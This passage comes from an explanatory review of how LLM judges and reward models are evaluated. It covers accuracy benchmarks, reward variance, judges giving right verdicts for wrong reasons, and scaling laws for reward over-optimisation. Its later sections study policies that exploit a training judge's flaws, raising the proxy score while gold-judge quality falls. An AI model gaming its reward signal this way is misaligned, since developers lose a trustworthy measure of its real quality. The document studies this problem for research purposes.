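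*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested seven reward models on these pairs in English and Chinese. The four scalar models averaged 52.7%, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Noisy labels are unlikely to explain this, because the filtering had removed pairs that divided the evaluators or had nearly equal scores. The three generative models all did better than chance, and the best reached 81.8% in English. *Beyond Correctness* attributes their better results to their ability to reason before giving a verdict. That is plausible, but the two groups also differ in training data, and seven models are too few to separate the causes.

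The best result in Chinese was 64.5%, 17 percentage points lower than in English. A judge's accuracy in English therefore may not apply to other languages, even on the same kind of task.

Judges may do better on more technical qualities. For *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, three people and three language models rated the same 300 outputs. The people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.69 to 0.72. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched two of the people about as well, at 0.69 and 0.70, but GPT-5.4 mini's correlation with one of the people was only 0.59. The three models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.79 to 0.86, so agreement among judges overstates their agreement with people.

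### Reward models against specialised metrics

Gehrmann's experiments compare general judges with older metrics designed for a single task. The first experiment used the hard part of a multilingual version of RewardBench, where the judge must pick the translation that human evaluators rated higher. It compared CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, with Aya Expanse, an open multilingual language model with 32 billion parameters.

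| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi did best on translations into Chinese and was one point behind the leader on translations into German, but it came last in both directions into English. These results support Gehrmann's complaint that the benchmark's creators should have included an older metric, though they don't show that CometKiwi is better overall. The creators had concluded from the low scores on hard pairs that the task needed more sophisticated methods, but an existing small model already did about as well as large ones, or better, in two of the four directions.

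Gehrmann's second experiment tested whether language models can judge if summaries are faithful to their sources. It used 7,793 examples from SEAHORSE, a multilingual collection of human ratings, and gave the models the same instructions as the original annotators. The models' judgments had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human ratings, while a dedicated metric trained on ratings from the same collection reached 0.59. Models with large reasoning budgets, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't match that metric.

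The best language model was right 73.9% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with each other. The dedicated metric did better, so human agreement is not a strict ceiling. Its advantage may come partly from learning the annotators' habits, and Gehrmann accepts that quirks in the annotations could explain the result. Learning those habits is useful for estimating a human win rate, because the aim is to predict what the raters will say, but it could cause errors when deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source.

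### Why 60% and 90% can both be correct

Published accuracy figures for one judge can differ by 30 percentage points even when all the calculations are correct, partly because evaluators treat ties differently. Suppose people declare a tie on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge that never declares ties picks the human winner on 560 of the other 800. Its accuracy is 70% if the evaluator drops the ties, 66% if each tie counts as half right, and 56% if ties count as errors. Some researchers also drop weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports accuracy on 291 of 821 judgements, leaving out ties and every pair where the user called one response only slightly better.

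The difficulty of the pairs has a larger effect. Take the 75% accurate judge from the best-of-n illustration, whose errors vary as much as the quality of the responses does. If two responses differ in quality by D standard deviations, the judge picks the better one with probability Φ(D / √2):

| Difference in quality (standard deviations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |
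| 3 | 98% |

Benchmark designers often create large differences in quality by pairing a strong model with a weak one. If the strong model's responses are on average two standard deviations better, the same judge is 87% accurate on randomly chosen pairs. But a judge that recognised only the strong model's style, and always picked that model's response, would be right 92% of the time. It would be useless for comparing two models that write in the same style.

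Measured agreement also depends on the type of label. A judge might pick the response that most people prefer on 90% of pairs. If individual voters side with the majority 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy against single votes is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Labels based on a known answer don't have this noise from voter disagreement. The number of options also changes the baseline. Random guessing scores 50% on a pair but 25% on most of RewardBench 2, where the judge has to find one good response among four (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

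The public Skywork model scores 94% on RewardBench but only about 60% on Arena's everyday requests. Likely causes are that Arena's paired responses are closer in quality, its labels are noisier and its requests differ more from the model's training data. Ties can't explain the drop, because Li and colleagues had already excluded them. Comparing two versions of the same chatbot involves much the same conditions as Arena, so the 60% figure is the better guide to how often the reward model will be right.

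## What does a judge's accuracy predict?

Pairwise accuracy is quick to measure, so developers use it to choose judges for tasks such as ranking models, selecting responses and training policies. It predicts success at some of these tasks much better than at others.

### Ranking models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 language models, taken from Chatbot Arena. They measured how often each judge picked the response the user had voted for, leaving out ties. They also ranked the 20 models by each judge's verdicts, and compared the ranking and the win rates behind it with those from human votes. The benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

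| Judge | Accuracy | Correlation with human ranking | Correlation with human win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions | 67.7% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Always picks the longer response | 59.8% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The Skywork model agreed with voters only slightly more often than chance, yet it ranked the language models better than Athene did, even though Athene was 10 percentage points more accurate. Always picking the longer response was also more accurate than the Skywork model, but it produced a poor ranking.

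The difference depends on whether a judge's errors cancel out. Under the error-rate formula, errors that are equally common in both directions shrink a model's lead but don't reverse it. If voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, a judge that agrees with 56.6% of votes, whichever model the voter chose, gives A a win rate of 51.3%. It takes about 5,700 prompts for A's lead to reach two standard errors with this judge, about 900 with a judge that has 66.6% accuracy, and about 100 with the voters.

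Using more prompts doesn't make the win rate more accurate if the judge's errors all favour the same model. Suppose voters like A and B equally, but A writes the longer response on 80% of prompts. A judge that always picks the longer response gives A a win rate of 80%, whether there are a hundred prompts or a million. In a test on pairs where voters had chosen the shorter response, this rule was right only 6% of the time, and its ranking of the models had a correlation of −0.99 with the human ranking.

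The Skywork model's results on smaller sets of prompts fit this explanation. On the 2,564 maths prompts, its rank correlation fell to 0.76, while Athene's stayed at 0.92. The drop may be due to the subject as well as the smaller sample.

Random errors probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so its win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the Skywork model's errors were purely random, it would give a model that voters prefer 60% of the time a win rate of only 51.3%. With a standard error nearly as large as that 1.3-point lead, its ranking would be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.95 with the human one.

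Disagreement among voters also lowers a judge's accuracy. If voters prefer model A's responses to model B's 60% of the time, a judge that always picks A matches only 60% of votes but ranks the two models correctly. The Skywork reward model may similarly recognise which models are generally better without predicting which response a voter will like on a particular prompt.

A judge can rank models well without estimating their win rates well. The Skywork model's win rates had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ones, compared with 0.81 for Athene, so Athene is the better choice for estimating a human win rate. A high rank correlation over a wide range of models is also weak evidence that a judge can separate two similar ones, as with the correlations claimed for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

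### Training policies and asking people to compare them

To find out which measure predicts the results of training, Frick and colleagues trained nine policies, each with a different reward model. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, the team paired each reward model's highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. They picked the rank of the lower-scoring response at random for each prompt and used the same rank for all nine reward models.

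They then trained the nine policies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Unlike the reinforcement learning loop described earlier, DPO in this form doesn't use the reward model to score new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies, the starting policy and two other Llama models without knowing which was which. The team collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024 and converted them into ratings.

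| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with human ranking | Policy's Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
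| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Only five of the nine policies scored higher than the starting policy. The best was 38 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons against the starting policy. The ratings' 95% intervals are about ±10 points, so the bottom four policies are indistinguishable from the starting policy.

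A reward model's accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of its policy's rating, while its rank correlation barely predicted it. Of the nine reward models, a Skywork model had the highest rank correlation but produced one of the weakest policies, and the OffsetBias model had the lowest but produced a good one.

Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy does better because it measures each pair separately, while a ranking combines many verdicts. The source of the responses probably matters too. During training, the reward model compares responses from one policy, so being able to tell strong models from weak ones is of little use. Another part of the benchmark tests the more relevant skill by pairing a correct and an incorrect answer from the same language model. The Skywork model with the good ranking picked the correct answer 56% of the time, compared with 64% for OffsetBias and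 69% for Athene-RM-70B.

The evidence that accuracy predicts training results is weaker than the reported correlations suggest. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their best measures, but with only nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also picked those measures as the best of many, which tends to exaggerate the correlation. For the overall accuracy in the table, the correlation is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, so much of it comes from one developer's reward models. Several members of the team had also worked on Athene, though this couldn't have influenced the votes, because voters saw the policies' names only after voting.

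In this experiment, reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce slightly worse policies. The team had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high scores, so this shows only that RewardBench couldn't distinguish between the leading models.

### Selecting responses and reinforcement learning

Accuracy is a much better guide when the judge only selects responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. They then used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses to each question from seven other tests, including maths, coding and general knowledge. The models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected.

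All 16 responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model trained on example answers but not on preferences. Malik and colleagues had tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for policies that already do well on a task.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also claim that scores on their benchmark, *RMB*, correlate positively with results on real tasks. RMB covers 49 kinds of request and has over 18,000 pairs of responses. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels, which agreed with human annotators on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. Some questions require a judge to score one good response above several worse ones, and accuracy on these predicted performance better than accuracy on pairs did. But Zhou and colleagues measured performance by using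 the reward models for best-of-n selection, so their claim doesn't extend to reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They averaged each policy's scores on nine tests of knowledge and skill. The starting policy averaged 54.1. The best-of-16 column in the table uses a different set of tests, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the last column.

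| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from a Tulu model, with reversed preference labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, with unfamiliar training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

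The nine reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by only about 1 point after PPO. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score of the nine, 55.5. Very low accuracy did harm the policy, and the reward model with the lowest score made it much worse than it was before training. Malik and colleagues conclude that reasonable accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

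The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best responses, but PPO with them barely improved the Tulu policy. The mismatch between these reward models and the policy was fairly small, since the Tulu and Llama models descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Weakening the penalty on divergence from the starting policy didn't close the gap.

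Malik and colleagues didn't establish the cause. They found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built from, but didn't show that this affects PPO. They advise developers to repeat the training recipe of the highest-scoring reward model on a model related to their own policy, rather than download that reward model. This advice is based on three reward models from one alternative starting point, so other combinations of policy and reward model may behave differently.

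### Accurate scores that barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that always ranks responses correctly is the best possible one. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. If a policy's usual responses to a prompt all get nearly the same score, training does little to make any of them more likely.

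Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − mean score)²

The averages are over the policy's own responses y to the prompt x. For example, suppose a policy writes one of four responses with equal probability. Reward model A ranks them correctly but gives them similar scores. Reward model B swaps the middle two, so it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but its scores for good and bad responses are much further apart.

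In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each response, a training step changes that number by:

step size × probability of the response × (its score − mean score)

Each response's probability is then proportional to e raised to its number. The table shows the result of one step of size 4.

| Response | True quality | Score from A | Score from B | Probability after training on A | Probability after training on B |
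|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.0 | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.495 | 0.6 | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.505 | 0.4 | 25.1% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.515 | 1.0 | 25.4% | 38.7% |

One training step raises the policy's average quality from 2.50 to 2.51 with A and to 2.84 with B, so B, the less accurate reward model, improves the policy about 27 times as much. The reward variance is 0.000125 for A and 0.13 for B.

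Multiplying all of A's scores by 30 would solve the problem here, but not if A already gave very different scores to other responses, such as nonsense or answers from a much weaker model, because those differences would grow too. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The important factor is how much of its range a reward model uses on responses the policy is likely to write.

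They prove a lower limit on the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount, which grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies that limit by 10. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while a model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can improve the policy quickly if it gives a very high score to one good response. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because policies produce different responses and a reward model may separate some sets better than others. This could explain the poor results with the Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues didn't report the variance of their scores.

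Some of the proofs use simplified policies like the one in the example, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge in place of people. Five reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different proportion of training pairs from the policy. Their accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses ranged from 59% to 66%, and their reward variance from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ordering exactly, so its accuracy was 100%, but squeezed the scores together, so its variance was 0.11.

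The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in the gold judge's score correlated 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. For the first few passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the gold judge directly.

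Razin and colleagues built the sixth reward model to be accurate and slow, which partly explains the negative correlation for accuracy. They say that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement. High variance mainly affects the speed of improvement. When training with an imperfect reward model went on long enough, the gold judge's score levelled off earlier than it did with direct training, and sometimes fell. In another experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the gold judge's, because it was inaccurate.

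The choice of responses used to measure accuracy also matters. The reward model trained only on pairs from other models was 76% accurate on other models' responses but only 59% accurate on the policy's own. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Most public benchmarks use responses from a fixed collection of models, so they can miss this problem.

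### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative judge can also pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to read. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write more bullet points instead of more sympathetic answers.

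To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair in three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, it combined explanations from human annotators. On RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, it received only the correct label and worked out a justification itself. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether each judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference as the reference, and a judge got credit only if it did and its verdict was also correct.

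This stricter measure separates judges that have similar accuracy. On HelpSteer3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode was right on 80% of pairs and gave a matching reason on 70%. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were 77% and 47%.

Lai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of seven judges and averaged its scores on eight tests. They compared these averages with the judges' benchmark results:

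| Benchmark | Correlation of accuracy with training outcome | Correlation of the stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The contrast depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but made the policy worse. Among the other six judges, the correlation calculated from the published HelpSteer3 scores is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons may therefore be most useful for catching an occasional bad judge that accuracy misses, which is a valuable benefit but a smaller one than the table suggests. The six judges are also closely related, since Lai and colleagues trained all of them from Qwen models of two sizes or versions.

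Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether other explanations matched them, so the stricter measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge being tested, only 2% to 6% of its correct verdicts failed the check, the lowest rate of any model on all three benchmarks. Human annotators mostly agreed with its decisions about whether explanations matched, but they checked only 53 cases, all from one judge.

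The reason a judge gives for a verdict may also not be what caused it. A judge could learn to write convincing explanations while still basing its verdicts on length or formatting, and checking the explanations wouldn't reveal this.

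## How fast does optimisation separate the score from quality?

Optimising against a judge usually improves quality at first but can eventually reduce it, so a developer needs to know when to stop. Finding that point requires measuring quality many times during optimisation, and human raters are too slow and expensive for that. Nearly all research on the question therefore uses a learned model in their place, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). The best-known experiment of this kind is by Gao and colleagues, and later studies have reused its design and formulas.

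### A large reward model in place of people

The gold judge in this experiment was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of prompts, and the gold judge marked whichever response it scored higher as the better one. The researchers kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also tried two even smaller models but dropped both because they did little better than chance.

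Each of these smaller models served as the training judge for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised the policy using either best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, or reinforcement learning with PPO. They tracked the training judge's score and the gold judge's score, which stood for true quality. Both scores start at 0 before optimisation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter training judge scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses, but scored a response about a tornado highest among 100. It gave the tornado response 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold judge gave the tornado response −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves. The gold score rises, levels off and then falls, while the training judge's score keeps rising.

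### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The square root is convenient because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change to the policy, so d behaves like a distance. The gold score then follows these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

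The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the training judge. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial rate at which quality improves, and b determines how quickly further optimisation reduces that improvement.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope at zero is infinite, but alternatives without this flaw gave worse predictions.

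The training judge's own score rises roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fits it poorly, and the researchers found no satisfactory formula for it. The laws therefore describe how quality changes with distance, but a developer can't use them to work out how much to subtract from a judged score.

Gao and colleagues treated the usual formula for best-of-n's divergence as exact, but it is only an upper bound, so the best-of-n values on the horizontal axis are also slightly uncertain.

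### Where each curve peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/2b, with a gold score of a²/4b. (One of the paper's captions mislabels a/2b, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b·exp(a/b − 1).

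The paper shows its values of a and b only in graphs, so the following example uses invented ones: a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | n required | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
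| 55 | – | – | 1.48 |
| 225 | – | – | 0.88 |

With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, and the entire gain is lost at 16 nats, or four times the peak divergence. Few developers would go that far, because it takes 24 million responses per prompt. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at about 55 nats and the gain is lost at about 403, or 7.4 times the peak divergence. Training runs can reach divergences on this scale, and Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation policy reached 250 nats.

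The location of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to b because b appears inside an exponential. Reducing b by 25%, from 0.20 to 0.15, would move the peak from 55 nats to 403. For best-of-n, a 25% reduction in b would move the peak only from 4 nats to about 7. A developer would therefore need a very precise estimate of b to calculate in advance when to stop reinforcement learning.

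### Judge size, data and policy size

Larger training judges gave better results with both methods. The constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count, which let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a judge of a given size. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted judges of every size, and only *b* fell as the judges grew. Under the formula, a smaller *b* delays the decline and raises the peak, so a larger judge matters more as optimisation goes further.

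More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.686. Repeating the same data barely helped, with four passes giving 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold may be specific to their setup, because larger models didn't need much less data to cross it and some of their unpublished results disagreed.

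The size of the policy made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between the training judge's score and the gold score. This suggests that the larger policy did not find the judge's weaknesses sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

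### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues tested the usual penalty on divergence from the starting policy at several strengths, using a judge and a policy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. But at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early.

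The penalty raised the training judge's score at a given divergence, but it also widened the gap between score and quality. A developer watching only that score would wrongly think the penalty had improved the policy. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

A penalty may still help a developer who doesn't know where quality peaks, by keeping training from running too far past that point. PPO also limits how far the policy can move from its own recent version, which slows the growth of the divergence. Gao and colleagues observed less over-optimisation from this built-in limit than from an explicit penalty and couldn't explain why. They say the whole result may be sensitive to the training settings.

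### Why divergence can't compare the two methods

In the example above, reinforcement learning at 9 nats is still improving while best-of-n is already past its peak. The two methods use divergence differently, so this comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is safer. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that the starting policy wrote, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at every step, building on the previous step, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

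Training makes some changes that are unrelated to the reward. A policy might replace one common phrase with another that is equally good, which increases the divergence but leaves both scores unchanged. A small, well-targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n comes close to the highest judged win rate possible for a given divergence, so reinforcement learning has little room to improve on it and can easily do worse.

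Gao and colleagues got a more useful comparison by plotting the gold score against the training judge's score. The methods look much more alike on that plot. Reinforcement learning initially needs a larger rise in the training judge's score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher.

### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO and related methods train a policy directly on preference pairs, so they have no separate training judge for the policy to exploit. But the policy contains an implicit judge, which scores a response by the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training, multiplied by a constant. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods over-optimise too.

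They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven settings for how strongly training restrained divergence. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset, and they used the models' win rate in place of the gold score.

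As divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. When the constraint on divergence was weak, policies often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Experiments with another model and a dataset of conversations produced similar curves.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence itself. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as their formula. These experiments therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right.

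The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest over-optimised much less, and hardly at all with IPO. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size has little effect. A likely explanation is that the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model here, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to gaps in the data. The loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs, which are a tiny fraction of what the policy could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. The loss is lowest whenever those two are equally probable, so a policy that almost always writes the third response, which no one has rated, can score as well as one that writes each of the first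 two half the time. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the policy is allowed, the achievable gain in quality grows as

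√min(log M, K)

The gain in quality is limited by whichever is smaller, the policy's divergence from its starting point or the amount of data used to train the judge. Increasing only the larger one doesn't help, because either the judge has learned too little to guide the policy or the policy can't move far enough to use what the judge has learned.

The proof uses a simplified model with a large stock of possible responses, whose qualities are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is suitable. Someone collects M comparisons without knowing the prompt or the qualities, and a policy uses the results to choose a suitable response. The starting policy has no information about quality, so its expected gain is zero.

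A policy can do better than average only by moving probability towards good responses, so the divergence limits the gain. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain of a policy K nats away to at most K/t + t·s²/2, for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/s gives the tightest bound, s√(2K).

The data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, it picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together the two limits give:

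gain ≤ s√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and fully ranks those responses. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked one, much as best-of-n would. Ranking √(2M) responses instead of 2M roughly halves the logarithm, so for large budgets the gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law, because each response is compared many times.

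The logarithm and the square root make extra data much less useful. The table shows how much the achievable gain rises when M grows a hundredfold and the allowed divergence grows enough to match, with log(pM) as the data limit.

| Comparisons | All responses suit the prompt (p = 1) | 1% of responses suit it (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | +29% | +73% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | +22% | +41% |
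| 1 million to 100 million | +15% | +22% |

Each hundredfold increase in the number of comparisons justifies only log 100, or 4.6, more nats of divergence. With p = 1, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

### How well the data law fits

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold judge. The training judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Arena, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each, and grouped them into 300,000 pairs. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 of the pairs. Each judge then selected from n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score its selections reached at any n.

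For the smallest judge, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. Gains clearly slow down about as sharply as the theory predicts. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0% and the two curves are hard to tell apart over this range of M. With the larger judges and error-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M, though it explained slightly less of the variation than for the smallest judge (97% for the 4-billion-parameter one).

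The researchers also added noise to the labels by drawing them from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 34% of them. The fit dropped to about 95% or 96%, and log M then did slightly better for the smallest judge. The results were similar when, instead of using best-of-n, they reweighted the responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

These experiments test only the part of the law that concerns data, because the researchers always used the best n they found. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest judge dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

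The law also doesn't describe over-optimisation. In the proof, the judge's score is the best possible estimate of quality given the data, so optimising harder for it never lowers expected quality, and the gain levels off. In Gao and colleagues' curves, quality eventually falls because real reward models are less accurate than that.

### The gold judge is also a learned model

All three studies measure quality with a learned model, so the model's mistakes are built into the measurement. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold judge gave the correct answer, "A sponge", a score of 0.48. It gave 0.55 to an answer about potholes, which the training judge had picked from 30,000 responses. By the gold judge's scores, the extra optimisation had improved the answer.

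Errors that the two judges share are a more serious problem. If both overrate confident prose, a policy that learns to write it will gain on both scores, and the experiment will show an improvement. Gao and colleagues, whose judges all had the same GPT-3 architecture, acknowledge that correlations between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk somewhat by taking the gold judge and the training judges from different model families.

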